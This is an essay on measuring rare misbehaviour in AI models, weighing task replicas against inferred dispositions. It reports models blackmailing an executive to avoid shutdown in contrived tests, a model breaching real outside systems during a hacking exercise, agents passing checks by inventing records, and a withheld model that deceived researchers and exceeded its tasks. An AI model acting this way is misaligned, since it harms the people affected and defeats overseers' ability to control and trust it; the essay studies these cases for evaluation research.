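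To see the pattern, write each probability as 10^−*d*, so that *d* is 4 for one in 10,000. Among the riskiest requests, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies *d* by roughly the same factor. If the riskiest request in 100 typically has *d* = 6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has *d* = 4, the factor is 2/3. For the riskiest in 100,000, the forecast is

*d* = 4 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 1.78,

which is a probability of about 1.7 per cent. Jones and colleagues justified the pattern with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with things like record floods, and fitted it to the ten highest probabilities in each test set.

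The method was tested on requests for help in making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72 per cent were that close, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests underestimated it 72 per cent of the time.

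Jones and colleagues also studied misaligned choices, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and measured how likely the model was to pick the misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question under each set. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. A developer most needs a forecast when no instructions in the test set have made the misaligned answer the more likely one. In those cases, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

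The largest of these extrapolations covered a factor of 1,000, and the requests used for testing and for checking always came from the same source. Angell and colleagues later showed that estimates for 30 per cent of their 7,725 rewordings could predict the worst cases among the other 70 per cent. But they split the rewordings at random, so both groups contained versions of the same 309 requests, and the unseen rewordings were not very new.

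### When a model gets new access

None of these methods can deal with a situation that has no examples. Weighting can correct for sampling risky cases too often, but it can't account for a case missing from the records. Jones and colleagues extrapolate on the assumption that future requests will resemble those already tested. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even weighted sampling would not be enough if a model's new capabilities created risks that old conversations don't bring out.

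A failure that is usually rare can become common when a model is given new access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent.

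Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 481 million internal transcripts that found four cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. Most of the transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do this, so four in 481 million is not a useful failure rate. All four cases came from hacking exercises built by the same partner, where a mistake had connected the model to the open internet. A developer about to give a model internet access needs the rate among cases with that access, which the overall count does not show.

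### The blackmail scenarios

Researchers can invent a rare situation instead of waiting for it to occur. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, tests in which models work as agents inside fictional companies. Palat's *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude’s blackmail behaviour?* describes the best-known test, in which Claude Opus 4 had access to the email system of a company called Summit Bridge. It found messages indicating that the company would shut it down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Its instructions included weighing the long-term consequences of its actions.

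Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96 per cent of the time. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) says Anthropic tested 16 models and gives blackmail rates of 79 to 96 per cent, though that range probably describes only the models that blackmailed most. Models often disobeyed direct orders not to do harm. They also blackmailed more often when their written reasoning treated the scenario as real, so the overall rate may understate how often they would blackmail if they never suspected a test.

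These rates no longer describe current Claude models. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario, and another about corporate espionage, with models from several companies and found no harmful action in 48 attempts. However, it tried each combination of model, scenario and prompting method only three times, and a model that misbehaved half the time would pass all three attempts one time in eight. The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios.

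### What a contrived scenario can show

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research of this kind with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The trainers of a chimpanzee called Nim had unknowingly prompted him to make the signs they hoped to see, and one researcher discovered this only by analysing the recordings systematically. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think that contrived scenarios can mislead in a similar way. The blackmail scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways of reaching its goal, as the scenario's designers acknowledged. In the critics' view, the result shows that models can behave unethically but gives little indication of how prone they are to do so in less contrived situations.

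They also suspect that some results seem alarming only because of the story around them. A model told to recommend one dessert may waver if it learns that another is better. They argue that this is formally equivalent to many findings in this research, including those in which a model wavers between finishing its task and shutting itself down. Without a harmless version for comparison, an experimenter can't distinguish resistance to shutdown from an ordinary response to conflicting instructions.

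A later experiment supports the criticism that the scenario left the model no way out. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, giving models an outside channel for escalating problems cut the blackmail rate across 10 models from 38.73 to 1.21 per cent. A small change to the situation had a large effect, as people who favour replicas would expect.

Defenders reply that these tests show what is possible, not how often it happens. Researchers who ran an earlier test, in which a model traded on inside information and then lied about it, called their result an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about its likelihood in practice. A single blackmail message refutes the claim that a model would never send one, and if the harm is severe, that may justify a safeguard. Summerfield and colleagues answer that a single case could be a fluke. A tennis player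 who wrongly calls one serve out may have made a mistake, and only a pattern would show that she cheats. But this objection is weak against a rate of 96 per cent, which is clearly a pattern within the scenario.

Their doubt about how often it would happen in real use is harder to answer, because that depends on two quantities:

rate in use = how often the situation arises × how often the model misbehaves in it.

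If a situation like the one at Summit Bridge arises once in 100 million conversations, a model that responds with blackmail 96 per cent of the time will do so about 10 times in a billion conversations. If it arises once in 10,000, the model will do so 96,000 times. The scenario can be used to estimate how often the model resorts to blackmail in such a situation, provided that real cases resemble the invented one, but not how often the situation arises.

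### Reaching beyond the tested cases

An evaluator who uses the blackmail result to predict what a model would do with control of a power grid is treating that result as a sign of some tendency present in both situations, since running a grid has nothing to do with an executive's emails. Even someone who prefers replicas has to make this kind of inference when there is nothing to replicate. The best argument for dispositions is that any forecast about a new situation assumes something about the model stays the same, and the evaluator might as well state that assumption and test it where she can.

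There is some evidence that tendencies carry over to new situations. Anthropic trained a model on a small set of chats in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas, and its rate of misconduct in the agentic misalignment tests fell to zero. The chats involved no tools, whereas in the tests the model acts on its own and uses tools to deal with a dilemma. The training had therefore apparently changed something more general than a habit of avoiding blackmail.

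But a model can also do well on the test without improving more generally. Blockport's *Anthropic*, a news report on the same research, reports that training on artificial temptations brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero. The model still did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models on cases that did not resemble those temptations. An evaluator who looked only at the blackmail score would have thought these models almost equally safe.

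In both comparisons, researchers could check how far the training carried over because they had also built the other situations. For a power that no model has had, there are no outcomes to check the inference against. Cronbach and Meehl wanted belief in a trait to rest on confirmed predictions, but the most important prediction here can be confirmed only by giving the model the power. If that prediction is wrong, the developer may find out from the resulting harm. Anthropic examined the Mythos 5 runs for evidence about the model's alignment only after the model had affected real people.

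Each time developers extend a model's access, they could collect some evidence about how well its measured dispositions predict its behavior. For instance, before a model first controls a browser, evaluators could record a forecast based on those dispositions and later compare it with what the model did. This would show whether such forecasts are more accurate than assuming that the model will misbehave as often as before. There would be few cases to learn from, though, and accuracy with browsers might not carry over to power grids.

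### Why most alarms are false when misconduct is rare

As the earlier example of lies about tools showed, most of a linear probe's flags can be false even if the probe is rarely wrong. The problem grows as misconduct becomes rarer. For example, a detector might catch 90 per cent of bad cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless ones. If one case in 1,000 is bad, the results for 100,000 cases will be as follows.

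| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad cases | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless cases | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are right, or about 8 per cent. If one case in 10 million were bad, only about one alarm in 111,000 would be right.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent may be optimistic. The detector that Williams and colleagues used to recognise tests wrongly flagged 5.38 per cent of real conversations. At that rate, fewer than 2 per cent of the alarms in the example would be correct.

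A second detector helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If such a detector were as accurate as the first and checked the 1,089 flagged cases, 81 bad cases and about 10 harmless ones would remain flagged. But two probes that both mistake obedience for honesty would tend to flag the same harmless replies, so the second would add little. A quick check is usually best followed by a different, more careful one. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, the first scan looked only for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. An earlier, narrower search had missed a set of transcripts containing one of the four incidents.

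The same arithmetic applies when the detector is used on a whole model, but nobody knows how common bad models are, and with a new power the detector's error rates are also guesses. If one model in 1,000 would abuse the power, an alarm raises the probability that this model would do so from 0.1 to about 8 per cent. If one in ten would, an alarm raises it to 91 per cent, and even a clean result leaves a probability of about 1 per cent. Whether an alarm should stop a release also depends on the possible harm. An 8 per cent chance that a model would sabotage a power grid is a good reason not to connect it to one, even though the alarm is probably false.

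## Where the comparison with testing people fails

Nobody knows how common bad models are, because nobody has tested a large number of models and then recorded what each one did. Work psychologists have done this with people for decades. Their validity coefficients come from conditions that seem almost too obvious to mention:

1. Researchers compare many people who are independent of one another.
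2. The person who takes the test is the person who does the job.
3. An applicant can take the same test only once or twice.
4. Nobody can look inside an applicant's mind.
5. Nobody raised the applicant to pass the test.
6. Each employee has separate failings.
7. Employers see how the people they hired turn out.

None of these fully holds for AI models. Some differences make testing harder and others make it easier, and they often affect replicas and inferred dispositions differently.

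### Few models, most of them related

Suppose an evaluator gives a test to 10 models, measures how each behaves after release and finds a correlation of 0.33, the average for work-sample tests in people. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.38 to 0.79, so the test could predict behaviour very well, not at all or in the wrong direction. At the same correlation, the interval for 25 models would run from about −0.07 to 0.64, and the evaluator would need about 36 models to rule out a correlation of zero.

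Even these intervals assume that the models are independent, and many are not. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of which were built from very few pre-trained ones. Models from different companies can be related too. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) reports that Mistral's Miqu-70B is not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B. Models can also become more alike without sharing weights (the numbers a network learns in training). In *TokenPrint* (2026), training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's outputs (distillation) made the student more similar to the teacher.

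A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Say that 25 models come from five developers, five from each, and that two models from the same developer correlate at 0.7 both in their test scores and in their conduct. For deciding whether scores and conduct are related at all, the 25 are worth about as much as

25 / (1 + 4 × 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 8

independent models.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a correlation among seven models that disappeared when they added more. They compared R-Judge, in which a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, with AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks. Among the seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records seemed less safe on AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64). Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random sets of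 seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction. Leaving out one developer's models changed the correlation for the full group to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer.

Stronger correlations can remain after adjusting for general knowledge. Across 19 models, Wang and colleagues found an adjusted correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Resampling whole developers gave an interval of 0.17 to 0.97. But both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation shows that two similar tests agree and provides little evidence about safety in general.

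*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used more data, covering 53 models from 31 families and 56 benchmarks, and also resampled by family. Safety benchmarks said to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias test that developers report for new commercial models, yet its rankings resembled those of reasoning tests more than those of other bias tests. By Cronbach and Meehl's standards, these results are a poor basis for inferring a disposition.

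Models may also differ too little on a test for any correlation to appear. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that almost every model passed almost every item on three datasets in HELM Safety, a widely used set of safety benchmarks. The average pass rate on these datasets was between 0.92 and 0.94.

An evaluator could create more subjects by giving one model many sets of instructions, as Kocielnik and colleagues did in their study of self-report. But these subjects share all their training, so an evaluator can learn little from them about the next model. Sühr and colleagues leave open whether a model should count as an individual or a population.

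The shortage of models is a bigger problem for inferred dispositions than for replicas. To learn what a questionnaire score or a probe reading predicts, an evaluator usually needs many models that differ in both score and behavior. But she can check a forecast based on a replica by comparing it with how the one model she tested behaves in deployment.

### Ranking models or forecasting one model's rate

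An employer choosing among applicants mainly needs to know who is likely to do better, and a correlation across people helps with that. A company choosing between two AI suppliers likewise mainly needs a comparison. A developer about to release a model needs to know whether it is safe enough, because the safest of three candidates may still be too dangerous. *READY or Not* (2026), from the company Scale AI, similarly proposes testing whether an AI agent reaches a required level of reliability in a particular workflow, with an acceptable amount of human oversight and at a tolerable cost.

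For that decision, the developer needs to know how often the model itself misbehaves, which a correlation across models doesn't show. Sühr and colleagues describe a similar problem in image recognition. When researchers rebuilt two well-known test sets, the models ranked in roughly the same order, but their accuracy changed a great deal. A developer could still have relied on the original ranking, but not on the original percentages.

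Evaluators can collect plenty of data on a single model's rate without testing other models. If graders flag 50 of 100,000 replies to different users, the 95 per cent interval is about 37 to 66 per 100,000. This interval accounts only for random variation, so OpenAI could not have detected the calculator-hacking error from it.

Disposition scores have no natural unit. To turn a probe reading or a questionnaire score into a rate, the evaluator has to check the rates of earlier models with similar scores. Williams and colleagues had only three earlier models when they did this for the challenging prompts.

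The shortage of models still partly limits what evaluators can learn from replicas. One accurate forecast shows that the method worked for one release. To learn how often it works, evaluators need to test it on many releases, and so far GPT-5.4 is the only one with such a test.

### A model changes after its test

People change after they are hired, mostly by learning the job, but they don't suddenly become different people. A company can, in one afternoon, rewrite a model's standing instructions, connect it to new tools or replace it with a new version under the same name.

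*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same activity becomes a different job when the materials, tools or role change. In one of its examples, a grant reviewer who receives a prepared dossier does different work from one who has to search a whole archive, because somebody has already selected the evidence in the dossier. If a test supplies the dossier but the finished product does not, the test covers a different job from the one the product will do.

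Replicas lose accuracy when the product changes. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method works when what a model can access suddenly changes. They also suspect they should have sampled conversations from only the most recent weeks, since rates of misbehaviour drifted so much while each model was in service. The remedy is to update the replica and rerun it after each change, which takes computing time but is far easier than retesting a workforce whenever the office buys new software.

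A lasting disposition should do better here, because by definition it survives at least some changes of situation, but evaluators still need to measure whether a given score does. *Machine Psychometrics* treats this as a question of reliability and proposes repeating each test with different tools, at different times and after updates. For example, an evaluator could measure a model's tendency to hide mistakes before and after giving it access to a payroll system. If the score stays the same but the model starts hiding more mistakes, the score is no use for forecasting that change.

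### Repeated runs and open minds

A mechanic who has repaired the test gearbox once will remember the fault the second time. A model can face the same case thousands of times with no memory of earlier attempts, so an evaluator can measure how often it misbehaves in that case. She can also change one detail and see what difference it makes. Sühr and colleagues count such experiments among the main advantages that AI researchers have over psychologists. Their examples include reordering the answers to a question and training several models on the same material so that they start with similar knowledge.

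Both approaches benefit from changing one feature of a conversation at a time. With a replica, an evaluator can find out which feature sets off the misbehaviour. An evaluator who infers a disposition can test a claim such as "this model hides failures when it feels threatened with replacement" by removing only the threat, which is nearly impossible to do with a person.

Repeating the same test conversations doesn't make up for having too few of them. Suppose a model always misbehaves in 1 per cent of conversations and never in the rest. An evaluator who runs 100 conversations 100 times each gets 10,000 replies but has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If she ran 10,000 different conversations instead, she would expect misbehaviour in about 100.

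A rerun is also exact only until someone has to reply to the model. After that, the evaluator needs a simulated user, and the choice of simulator affects the result. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a study that compared simulated shoppers with real people in four countries. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

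A developer can also read a model's internal activity, whereas an employer can't do this with an applicant. This mainly helps evaluators who infer dispositions, since they no longer have to depend on what the subject says about itself. The low validity of personality questionnaires in people is also weak evidence against linear probes, because no employer has ever used anything like a probe. Probes have performed poorly on unfamiliar data, but that evidence comes from tests on AI models, not on people. Reading a model's written reasoning also helps evaluators who use replicas.

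### Models trained to pass

Some applicants study practice books, but none has read every published test together with its answers. Prunty and colleagues say that psychological tests written for people are probably in language models' training data, either directly or as close copies. A model that does well on a test of whether it understands people's beliefs may therefore only be matching the question to similar ones it has seen. Sühr and colleagues add that developers may deliberately tune models to popular benchmarks, a practice known as "benchmaxxing".

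Scoring rules often leave room for this. The main score on R-Judge is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches (recall) with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right (precision). In the version that Wang and colleagues used, 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. A model that answers "unsafe" every time catches them all and is right 52.7 per cent of the time, so its score is

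2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.690.

That beats five of the 21 models they tested, all of which did distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Realistic tasks can have the same defect. Hua and colleagues examined 25 programming tasks in which an agent has to connect several systems. In 13 of them, the agent could hand over altered data, such as invented records, and still pass every check. Caban cites an airline-booking test in which agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the tasks. A model trained on tasks like these could earn its reward by inventing records or doing nothing, and its rising score would look like progress.

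Questionnaires and published scenarios are the most likely to end up in a model's training data, because they are fixed and easy to copy. Conversations that users had after the model finished training are much safer, since the model can't have seen them. But the problem returns if a developer collects the model's failures from last month's traffic, trains the next model on them and then tests it by replaying the same conversations. Developers should keep test conversations separate from training conversations.

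### One flaw in every copy

Suppose an employer hires 1,000 cashiers, each with a 1 per cent chance of being a thief. The employer should expect about 10 thieves and will almost never get more than 20. Suppose instead that a developer releases a model that has a 1 per cent chance of being dishonest, and a shop runs 1,000 copies of it as cashiers. The expected number of dishonest copies is still 10, but in 99 cases out of 100 there will be none, and in the remaining case there will be 1,000.

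A large employer can rely on averages over many separate decisions, but a developer makes one decision for all copies of an AI system. Testing one copy is informative about every other copy with the same instructions and tools, whereas an employer can't learn about 999 cashiers by testing one. Task replicas are therefore more efficient for testing AI than for testing people, but any flaw the evaluator misses will be present in every copy.

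Different models share mistakes as well. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The errors correlated at 0.77 on average, whereas those of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters have errors of similar size, averaging their answers reduces the typical error by about 32 per cent when the errors correlate at 0.2, but only by about 8 per cent at 0.77. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models give the same wrong answers more often when they share a developer or an architecture, and when they are more accurate.

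Shared errors are a particular problem when one model grades another. Caban offers a simple rule for how flaws add up in a test. If the tasks lose 30 per cent of the valid information, the simulated user 20 per cent and the grader 25 per cent, at most

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42 per cent

remains. The rule is a rough guide and not a theorem, and Caban warns that it is too optimistic when all the parts come from the same company, because they may have the same biases. In the deployment simulations by Williams and colleagues, the grader was GPT-5 and the models it graded were from the GPT-5 series. That doesn't make the results wrong, but a grader from another developer would have been a useful check. Disposition measures have the same weakness when a language model labels the examples of deception used to train a probe.

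### No record for a model held back

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian article based on Reuters, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had improved in some ways, such as avoiding work less, but still fell short on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done.

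OpenAI may well have been right, but nobody will learn how often this version would have misbehaved in public use, because a developer can check a simulation's forecasts only by releasing the model. Developers therefore eventually discover dangers that a simulation missed, but not false alarms that led them to withhold a model.

Employers face a milder form of this problem, known as range restriction, but some have hired people without looking at their test scores. A developer can't responsibly release a model that seems dangerous just to complete its data. If a test's true correlation with misbehaviour is 0.33, and the spread of scores among released models is 0.4 times that among all candidates, the correlation among released models would be about 0.14. Telling that apart from zero would take about 200 independent models.

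Withholding models also biases the forecasting record for released models. A developer that releases only models forecast to misbehave little will sometimes release one whose forecast was too low by chance. Even if its forecasts err equally in both directions across all models, the released ones will on average misbehave somewhat more than forecast.

For released models, real-world outcomes exist, but few people connect them with test scores. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* argues that benchmark developers seldom say what real-world quantity a score represents, and that scores fail to track harm unless they are calibrated against results in the field. It also found that 143 of the benchmarks it surveyed (68 per cent) test only a single exchange.

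The missing outcomes are a bigger problem for inferred dispositions, because showing what a high score means requires bad models as well as good ones. Misbehaviour in a faithful replica is at least an example of the conduct in question. But unlike employers, evaluators who infer dispositions can create bad cases on purpose, as in the audit described earlier of a model with a planted objective. A developer could train dozens of models with different hidden flaws and test whether a probe detects them, although flaws that arise by accident may look different inside the network. Records of how a withheld model behaved when the company's own staff used it could also supply some of the missing outcomes.

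### The case for borrowing anyway

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop giving AI models tests designed for people. They start from the usual equation for an answer to a questionnaire item,

*X* = α + λ × ξ + ε,

where ξ is the trait, λ is how strongly the trait shows in the answer, α is the item's baseline and ε is noise. Comparing two groups' scores makes sense only if the item works in the same way in both, a property known as measurement invariance. If λ is large for people and near zero for models, the same score means different things.

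Many personality questionnaires pair a statement such as "I am talkative" with its opposite, "I am quiet", and reverse the scoring of the second. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to both scores 4 and 2, which average to 3. Human averages on one standard questionnaire lie between 2.89 and 3.66, so a model that gives the same answer to everything can look like a normal person. Validating these tests for models is also hard. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that psychologists validate a test on a sample that represents the people it is for, but nobody has defined the equivalent population of models.

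Defenders of borrowing can accept most of this, because they mainly want to borrow methods, not human scores. *Machine Psychometrics* asks researchers to show that any new measure of a model's dispositions is reliable, valid and invariant across models and settings. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) goes further, arguing that scores from human questionnaires can be useful as controlled measurements of behaviour even if the human trait behind them doesn't carry over. A developer could track how an update changes a model's answers without believing that the model has a personality. That use is reasonable, but the change in answers may not predict any change in conduct.

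Prunty and colleagues defend borrowing from personnel selection most directly. They concede that employers test for what distinguishes one applicant from another and assume that all of them can see, remember and hold a conversation. An AI system may know far more than any applicant and still lack one of these basic abilities, so Prunty and colleagues include them in their profiles. They ask employees about the work rather than the AI, because employees know their own jobs better. They compare the resulting suitability scores to an aptitude assessment, which can shortlist candidates but does not replace a probationary period.

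This is a good answer for choosing which tasks to try first. A release decision still depends heavily on the probation, which for a deployed model means a replica or a small, closely watched release. The method was validated on simulated agents with known abilities, which shows that it can recover an ability but not that the suitability scores predict how well a system will do the work.
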